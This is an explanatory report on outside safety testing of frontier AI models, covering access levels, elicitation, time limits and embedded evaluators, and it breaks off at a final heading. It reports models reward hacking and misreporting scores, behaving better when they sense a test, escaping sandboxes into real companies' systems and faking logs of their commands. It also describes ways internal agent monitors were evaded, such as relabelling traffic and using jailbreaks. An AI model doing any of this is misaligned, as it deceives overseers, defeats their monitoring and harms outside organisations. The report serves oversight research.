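# Third-party collaboration with AI labs: external safety testing, data suppliers, access and safety-washing

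## Who works with the labs from outside, and in what roles

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and let outsiders do some of this testing. Other outsiders review the labs' written safety arguments, or sell the labs test questions and training data. These third parties are organisations that are neither part of the lab nor ordinary customers of it. Most work with a lab by agreement, and the terms of that agreement greatly affect the value of their findings.

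### Model evaluations and when they happen

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a British government team's account of its first year, describes the main types. The type that needs the fewest resources is a set of questions that software runs and another AI model grades, using marking schemes written by experts. In an agent evaluation, the model gets tools and must complete a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" that the testers hid in a target computer system. In red teaming, human experts probe the model's abilities and safeguards. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute expected a light automated round to take one to two weeks, including reporting, and a round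 with full red teaming to take several weeks.

According to an online profile titled *METR*, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) gave a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to find. The model found four, compared with two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with the same insights, test them and implement them. It also noted that the model judged the quality of ideas badly and drew overconfident conclusions, which the score alone would not have shown.

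A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training. A tester who does it poorly will make a model look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute admitted in the same account that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might.

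Testers can examine a model at several stages. During training, they can test checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model. The lab's own staff then use the model internally, often long before the public hears of it. Testers can try a near-final version shortly before release, and anyone with an account can try the public version afterward. Testing before release is not enough, because a model can gain abilities later. The institute gives the examples of a new web-search tool, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and an outsider's discovery of a better way to elicit abilities the model already had.

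Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often got only a model's final checkpoint, just before launch. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier. A model in internal use might start running without authorisation inside the company, or try to corrupt its successor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of an attempt to assess risk independently of launch dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model for a fixed one-month assessment window, including its raw chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). METR then assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies.

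### Why outsiders need private access

Labs do not publish everything relevant to safety. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of the information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic also removed material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it aimed to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Labs therefore show the evidence to a few outsiders, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they are allowed to. These outsiders must be able to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by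 codename. Readers cannot fully check the outsiders' conclusions, so it matters a great deal who the outsiders are.

### Who the outsiders are

The best-known outside collaborators are independent research organisations that specialise in evaluation. METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access that they provide. In November 2026 it published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert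 their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, are in the same programme. OpenAI sets out the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute can draw on national-security expertise that private groups lack. METR lists it as a funder, so government and private testers are not entirely separate. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists both among the bodies the company works with. Government testing has had problems. In April 2026, Transformer published *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, which also reported that CAISI was about to get a new director.

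Some outside evaluators specialize in one kind of harm. SecureBio works on biological risk, and OpenAI counts SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. Anthropic named SecureBio as one of its evaluators in October 2026. Consultancies are newer to this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a deal for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

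Data suppliers provide test questions, data that people have written or rated, or tasks for a model to train on. For example, the research group Epoch AI produced FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI.

In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, access to early versions of GPT-4. By that November the British government was building its own testing team, and in 2024 governments began testing models before release. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model, and in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) it listed the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs. METR's four-company exercise began in February 2026. In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,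 during a cybersecurity evaluation, and in September the heads of several frontier labs called for embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside the lab. By mid-November a METR team had employee-like access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed up its four assessors.

### What the labs want from them

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the fullest statement from the labs' side. The Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, divides outside work by purpose. Confirmation means checking what the lab has already done. An assessor may rerun the lab's tests with the same prompts and scoring, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods, including attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would. Supplementation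 means providing the lab with expertise or extra staff. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation is less about judging safety claims than about building tests for the lab's internal use.

OpenAI reports using outside experts both to review its safety tests and to test models themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to see how dangerous it could become if someone adapted it for biological or cyber attacks. It asked outsiders to criticise the method and results because, it said, few organisations beyond the big labs have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it asked a panel of experts to try out biological scenarios on a version of the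 model that refuses nothing, then score how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with someone like themselves.

The gpt-oss review is decent evidence that outsiders can improve a lab's work, but weaker evidence that they can check it, since OpenAI chose the question and produced the data. Neither document offers outsiders a veto over a release. The Forum presents third-party assessment as a complement to a lab's internal safety processes, not a replacement, and allows that sufficiently independent lab staff could do some of the open-ended testing. By September 2026 OpenAI was more specific about what it wanted. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported four priority areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes.

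### Evaluator, auditor, contractor, supplier

People use the terms "evaluator", "auditor", "contractor" and "data supplier" loosely, which tends to make the lab being tested look better. An evaluator measures a model's abilities or behaviour, or assesses a lab's safety practices. It may choose its own methods and doesn't have to give a verdict. An auditor checks stated claims against a fixed standard, has a right to the evidence, and is accountable for its verdict. A contractor does work that the lab specifies and pays for, and delivers the result to the lab. A data supplier provides material used to train or measure a model.

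Each word describes what an organisation does in one engagement, so the same organisation can be an evaluator in March and a contractor in June. The contracts are little help in identifying the role. In the excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements with pre-release testers, the tester is "Supplier" in two clauses, while a third refers to a "Researcher".

Nobody can yet audit a frontier model in the full sense of the word, mainly because there is no fixed standard to audit it against. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe. Two years later, when Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify a developer's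 specific safety claims, which would bring evaluation closer to auditing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in September 2026, commits companies to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", so a lab can keep that promise without being audited.

METR addressed this confusion early. In a post titled *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, online by May 2024, it stated that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work on GPT-4 and Claude had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations. All of it was covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to report its findings to anyone outside the labs. No one had formally committed to letting the results affect a release. METR's access was also too limited for meaningful oversight. With GPT-4, its testers could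 not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI launched. Under the definitions above, this work was a limited form of evaluation.

METR has since come closer to auditing. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR had stated claims to check and published its opinion of them, which it later revised to cover changes Anthropic planned to make. This was still a review rather than an audit, because METR judged the argument on its merits without an agreed standard and had its access by agreement.

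OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, which is a more unusual arrangement. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Both used simulated scenarios to look for sabotage, self-preservation, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the companies released their results at the same time that August, and no model looked seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, even giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

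Each lab was a technically strong outside evaluator of the other, but their independence is less certain. Competitors have a motive to look hard for each other's faults, but each also knows that the other is about to publish on its models, and both gain if the public thinks well of the industry. The exercise was also modest, since OpenAI described it as a study of what the models tend to do, not a full threat assessment.

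A firm can be both a data supplier and an evaluator. Epoch AI supplied OpenAI with FrontierMath and, according to the same online profile of METR, tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. The definitions handle this case easily because the two roles involved different labs. Holding both roles with the same lab is more of a problem. A firm that sells a lab training tasks and then tests the resulting model may be measuring how well the lab used its product, and it could lose a customer by reporting a harsh result.

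The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out such a firm as an embedded evaluator if the sales were large. Its signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the lab and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on results, which meets the second condition but doesn't address the first. Accenture's position is less clear. Anthropic pays it, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government money would be better. The payment doesn't breach the letter's terms, because a fee for the evaluation is not "other" business. But Accenture also makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, and a firm that installs a lab's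 models for its clients benefits when those clients believe the models are safe.

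## Access: what a tester can see and what that allows them to conclude

An outside tester can miss a danger or overstate one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that wider access reduces both errors. It divides access into contact with the model, information about it, and time. Contact with the model starts at "black-box" access, where the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. "Grey-box" access also lets the tester train the model further and see some of its internals, and "white-box" access opens up nearly everything. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) made the basic argument earlier. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so the 2026 paper develops the earlier one more than it independently confirms it.

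### Querying the model

Once a lab has released a model, anyone can test it through the public interface. This shows how the product behaves for ordinary users, but it's a poor way to find out what the model can do. Safeguards block dangerous requests, so a tester may mistake a refusal for inability, and usage limits can stop a tester from running enough trials for a reliable result. The public can also already use the model by the time a tester finds a serious danger.

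Access to an early checkpoint lets outsiders test a model while the lab can still change it or delay its release. But the lab will release a different version. Later training can add abilities, so a reassuring result may no longer hold at launch. It can also remove bad behaviour, so an alarming result may overstate the danger of the final product.

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could act on their own in the world, for example by acquiring resources and copying themselves, and found them ineffective at it. The testers had neither a version trained further for the task nor the launch version. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, the document a lab publishes to describe a model's testing and safeguards, that a reliable judgement would need both. The failure was therefore weak evidence about the version the public received, although a success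 would have been a real warning.

A lab can give testers a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to answer even unsafe requests, so that they can tell whether the model is unable to do a task or just refuses to. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* includes a set of long questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. The helpful-only version of o3 scored above 20% in every stage, while the launch candidates refused every operational planning step. A tester with access only to a launch candidate would have recorded those refusals without learning whether the model could answer. However, a helpful-only score measures the model without its safety training, so treating it as the risk from the public product overstates the danger. To estimate that risk, a tester also needs to know how hard the safeguards are to break.

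### Reading the model's reasoning

A score doesn't show how the model got it. METR found that o3 sometimes engaged in reward hacking, or tampering with a test to get a high score instead of doing the task. In one example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the model was supposed to solve programming-contest problems. It replaced the scoring program with one that always returned success, then reported perfect accuracy. When the task was to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR counted successful hacks as zero, but someone who saw only the scores the model obtained would have overestimated its programming ability.

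The opposite problem is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work, METR noticed nothing in o3's outputs that suggested sandbagging, but sandbagging wouldn't necessarily show up there. Detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. The raw chain of thought helps a tester tell a real failure from a refusal or a low-effort attempt. It may also contain a remark that the situation looks like a test, and a model may behave better when it notices signs of one.

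*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to measure how speculation about being tested affected its behaviour. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test of this model could therefore have understated its misbehaviour by almost half. To run the experiment, the researchers had to be able to change the reasoning and let the model continue from there, which requires more access than reading it.

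Reasoning text has a limit that no amount of careful reading will fix: the model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

### Retraining the model and looking inside it

A tester who is allowed to fine-tune a model can test what it could do if someone deliberately trained it for a harmful purpose. This is most relevant when the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, or when customers can fine-tune the model themselves. If the model still performs badly after suitable training, the tester has better evidence of a real limit than prompts alone could give. But a low score could also result from poor training, which would leave a real danger undetected. Enough training can also teach a model something it didn't know, so a high score may reflect the tester's work as much as the model's original ability. Such a score would overstate the danger if a real attacker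 couldn't have done the same training.

Deeper access includes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Anthropic used them to look for signs that Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but didn't say so. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found such signs at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Using a newer technique that translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. When its researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to test-awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some forms of misbehaviour became more common.

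These results are good evidence that reading the chain of thought is not enough. They are weaker evidence that outsiders in particular need to see activations, because Anthropic's own staff did the work, and Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. Still, outsiders cannot confirm a lab's findings of this kind without similar tools. Apollo proposes a rule of parity, under which outside evaluators would get the equivalent of any access the lab's internal evaluation relied on, unless the lab can show that they don't need it. That seems reasonable, and labs would only have to provide things they have already built for themselves.

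White-box tests can also produce false positives and false negatives. A detector trained to find test-awareness may react to something that often accompanies it, such as an artificial-sounding prompt, or it may miss a form of awareness that its training examples didn't include. Outsiders also have little experience using these methods on the models that matter most. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that white-box access had been shown to be useful mainly on open models, and that no external evaluator had piloted it on a closed one.

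### Documents and staff

Testers can't learn how a company uses its own models, or how well it monitors them, just by prompting the models. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR received the unredacted report, a draft internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and written answers to its questions. It also interviewed key employees. In a later assessment of four companies, METR combined tests of internal models with nonpublic information about their use. It concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). Tests of the models alone could have supported the claim about ability, but could hardly have supported a conclusion about the companies.

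The main weakness of this evidence is that the lab usually chooses what to hand over. A tester who gets an incomplete file can miss a danger without knowing that anything was left out. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure by how much the lab reveals. For a lab's own test results, the minimum is a bare assurance. OpenAI once gave METR one, saying that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The next level is a description of the lab's methods and sample sizes, followed by full internal reports with transcripts. Employee-like access, which METR had at Anthropic by November 2026, makes a tester less dependent on what the lab selects.

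One form of access doesn't fully make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A backdoor may be almost impossible to find by querying the model, even for a tester who has the whole training dataset and a full description of its intended behaviour.

### The elicitation gap

Two testers can also get very different scores from the same model. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) collects several cases, the best known of which involves RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches a basic solution that the model receives at the start, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Claude 3.6), while METR had measured 0.51. Anthropic measured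 0.24 for its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the score differed about ten times as much between the two testers as between the two models.

It is unclear how much of that gap comes from elicitation. Anthropic says in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that it ran a modified set of four tasks and that infrastructure differences made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. In the earlier post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Stein-Perlman acknowledged that METR's way of reporting its results was complicated and that he hadn't looked into it. He objected that Anthropic should have mentioned METR's higher score and explained the difference. That objection holds whatever caused the gap, because the system card gave no indication that METR had scored more than twice as high with an older model.

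A second case is easier to take apart. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, and concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their present state. Its prompt gave the model a whole source file and demanded a bare answer, with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, let models reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger over up to 16 steps. They also allowed repeated tries, counting a problem as solved if any try worked, since a program can check automatically whether an attack has succeeded. The model in the most striking result was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On the "buffer overflow" test, where the model must exploit a memory error, Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for it. Glazunov and Brand got these scores:

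| Method | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reasoning and tools accounted for most of the improvement, and repeated attempts accounted for the rest. Small changes to the prompt also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 0.26 with tools and 20 tries, but up to 0.72 when the prompt included a one-sentence instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability.

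Stein-Perlman agrees that GPT-4 Turbo lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but he argues that Meta's low scores could not have established this. Glazunov and Brand thought that such tools still needed substantial progress before they could matter to working security researchers. The same experiment also produced some scores that overstated the models' abilities. In a second group of tests, many programs crashed if the input contained almost any unexpected character, which gave the models an easy way to succeed. When Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

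The number of attempts allowed can change a lab's own figures just as sharply. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. Counting the best of several attempts makes sense when a user can easily recognise a good answer, as in much programming work, but it would overstate the danger when the user gets only one attempt or can't tell which answer is right.

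Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, since labs reveal too little about their elicitation for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large errors happen, but not how often. His broader criticism is that labs don't explain which results would change their minds. He is a little too harsh on OpenAI's biology tests when he says o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four. On one of those three, which covers errors in laboratory procedures, OpenAI reports that every version of o3 fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54%, and only the helpful-only version with web browsing beat the median expert's 42%. His broader criticism still applies, because OpenAI judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices without saying what score would have shown that they already could.

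### Time

Good elicitation takes time, and in 2025 outside testers often had little. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with six months of testing for GPT-4. That comparison covers all testing, not just external testing, and outsiders did not have deep access to GPT-4 despite the longer schedule.

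METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini over 15 days. OpenAI shared some of its internal results and helped METR interpret its own. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it had used only "simple agent scaffolds" (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores.

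Short tests can still show some of what a model can do. METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which was above what METR had projected from earlier trends. If METR was right about elicitation, more testing time could only have raised this estimate, so it works well as a minimum but not as a maximum. METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI's earlier o1-preview. That model did no better on METR's tasks than the best public models, but METR said that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do.

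Other testers had even less time. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, and the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build software around a particular model, or repeat tests that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Longer testing periods add delay, and the model may change so much in those weeks that the testers end up assessing something the lab no longer plans to release.

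### What a clean result rules out

Even a tester with plenty of time can run a model only a limited number of times, which limits how rare a failure they can rule out. Suppose a tester runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If each run independently has probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. That value is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1%, which still permits up to 10,000 failures in a million runs. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

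METR found that o3 engaged in reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one of METR's main sets of tasks. At that rate, a tester who did 300 runs would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing no reward hacking, while a million runs would contain about 7,000 cases.

The limit also applies only to the checkpoint and the mix of tasks in the sample. On the graphics-chip task, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts (about 21%). A tester whose 300 runs included nothing like that task would have no reason to expect such a rate. Running ten tasks 30 times each also gives weaker evidence than running 300 different tasks, because the runs are no longer independent samples of what users will ask for. If the model behaves better in tests than in real use, more runs will only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

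Grey-box access can show a tester the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. The tester can then estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. This makes rare outputs easier to measure, but the tester still has to think of the right prompts.

### What access costs the labs

Labs have real reasons to limit testers' access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that testers with grey-box access might work out details of a model's design from its output probabilities. Leaked notes on how to get around safeguards would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An organisation that works with several labs may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Closer access also takes up staff time, because the lab has to set up controls and supervise the visitors.

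Two security incidents at METR in 2026 illustrate the risk of theft. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server held a key to METR's account for public models, and a flaw in an AI-written app had disabled the login check without warning. Attackers found the server, asked an agent for the key and got it. Over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000, as METR (2026) disclosed. METR's own large experiments had made heavy use and strange error messages seem normal. The model's developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill and could not cap spending on the key.

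The May incident came closer to exposing the labs' confidential data. Attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models systematically probed METR's public systems and sent its staff phishing messages. During that period, METR accidentally left unpublished evaluation data accessible through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it mistakenly included some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers never discovered how to exploit it and that nobody took sensitive data in either incident, but it calls both near-misses. It has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications onto separate infrastructure.

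A model under test can also do damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this to a misconfiguration in that environment. The models were running without their cyber safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. Separately, that August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, also without those safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI's models had also broken out of an isolated test environment that summer, so these incidents are a stronger argument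 for better containment than for keeping outsiders away.

Most of the protections that Charnock and colleagues suggest come from other industries: temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, document rooms on the lab's premises, and nondisclosure agreements. Testers can also study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers. The paper concludes that grey-box access with substantial information is "clearly within reach" for frontier labs. One reason it gives is that labs already accept outside assessments voluntarily. This is weak support, because a lab willing to accept a shallow test may still find a deep one too burdensome. The technical proposals are more persuasive. If METR's sensitive model data had stayed on the labs' own systems, the vulnerability in its transcript viewer would not have exposed any of it. However, a lab that hosts the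 evaluators' work can also monitor it.

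## Evaluators working inside the lab

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. In an embedded evaluation, staff from another organisation spend weeks or months inside the lab, using its internal systems, reading its records and questioning the people who work there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, measures the evaluators' access against that of the lab's own staff who assess similar risks, or of its senior alignment researchers. This "employee-like" access is limited, since few employees can see everything.

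A pre-release test is much shorter and concerns only the model. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see its chain of thought on two of those days. It tested the model in six environments designed to reveal strategic deception or sabotage. A test like this can't show how OpenAI trained the model or what the model had been doing inside the company.

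Charnock, Williams and colleagues compare a long-term presence inside a lab to resident inspection in banking. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps staff on site at banks with assets of more than $500 billion. These examiners act for the state, and a bank cannot turn them away, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation and has no power to order changes. The contrast with US meat production is even greater. Nobody there may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present, but a lab can go on training models without its evaluators in the building.

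### Why a test of the finished model is not enough

The first argument for embedding evaluators in a lab is that a test just before release comes too late to prevent any harm a model does while the lab is using it internally. Labs use unreleased models to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. These internal agents may have fewer safeguards than the public product, and some can access model weights or start training runs.

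The danger also depends on the company running the model. The same model is riskier in a lab whose monitors miss much of its activity than in one that catches most problems quickly. Apollo Research says an evaluator would need to know, for example, whether the monitors cover every internal deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

Finally, the model may recognise the test. During one stage of o3's training, the share of cases in which it remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20%, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can measure the final rate but cannot find out what caused the rise. More worryingly, signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from the released version because the model has stopped writing down the relevant reasoning or has learned to word it innocently.

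Apollo Research had a milder version of this problem with a model called Argon. Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but commented much more often on being tested. When Apollo asked it whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo therefore trusted the improvement less.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the standard example of a problem that late testing misses. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' reasoning but was not running them on that evaluation.

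Embedded evaluators might not have prevented the break-in. They would have had to be there already and to ask which activity went unmonitored. With the right access, they could have found the answer, which isn't in OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but that percentage doesn't show how dangerous the missed traffic is.

### The first visits

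The first embedded evaluation took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The system monitored only traffic that it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs, would relabel an agent's traffic so that it avoided monitoring. A separate bug, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours, left unmonitored the "subagents" that an agent starts to help it. Simple jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, also reliably got past the monitors, even when METR gave the monitors a warning about the attack.

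These results are good evidence for embedding evaluators. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outsider with access only to the model could not have found it. But the results come from one person's work on a subset of one company's monitors, so they don't show how many similar flaws remain.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI help with the analysis. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands and outputs.

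The investigators could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site still helped, because they could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and request a fuller set of transcripts when the first was inadequate.

In a separate three-week exercise, two researchers from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid the monitors. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to them.

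### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote him as "unilaterally committing" Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that labs follow their stated safety practices. He offered an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors.

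The title refers to a larger plan by Amodei and other lab leaders to control the pace of AI development. Apollo Research describes embedded evaluators as the plan's first step. If labs agreed to limit their training runs, for example, each would want proof that the others were complying. Much of that proof would be in computing records and training systems that outsiders normally can't see.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea without committing to it.

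The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate pledge, is weaker on this point than Altman's promise. A lab could arguably meet the accord's requirement for outside "auditors or evaluators" with the kind of pre-release testing that OpenAI had arranged since 2023, whereas keeping Altman's promise would require letting evaluators see how the company works.

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on 22 September, as Constantin reported, and announced agreements with four of them on 16 November. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be the only frontier labs with such arrangements. Google and Meta had given METR private information for its four-company risk report, but that did not put evaluators inside either company. Other labs need them too. Reports in August described a Meta model that reached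 the internet from a misconfigured test environment and compromised another company's systems.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

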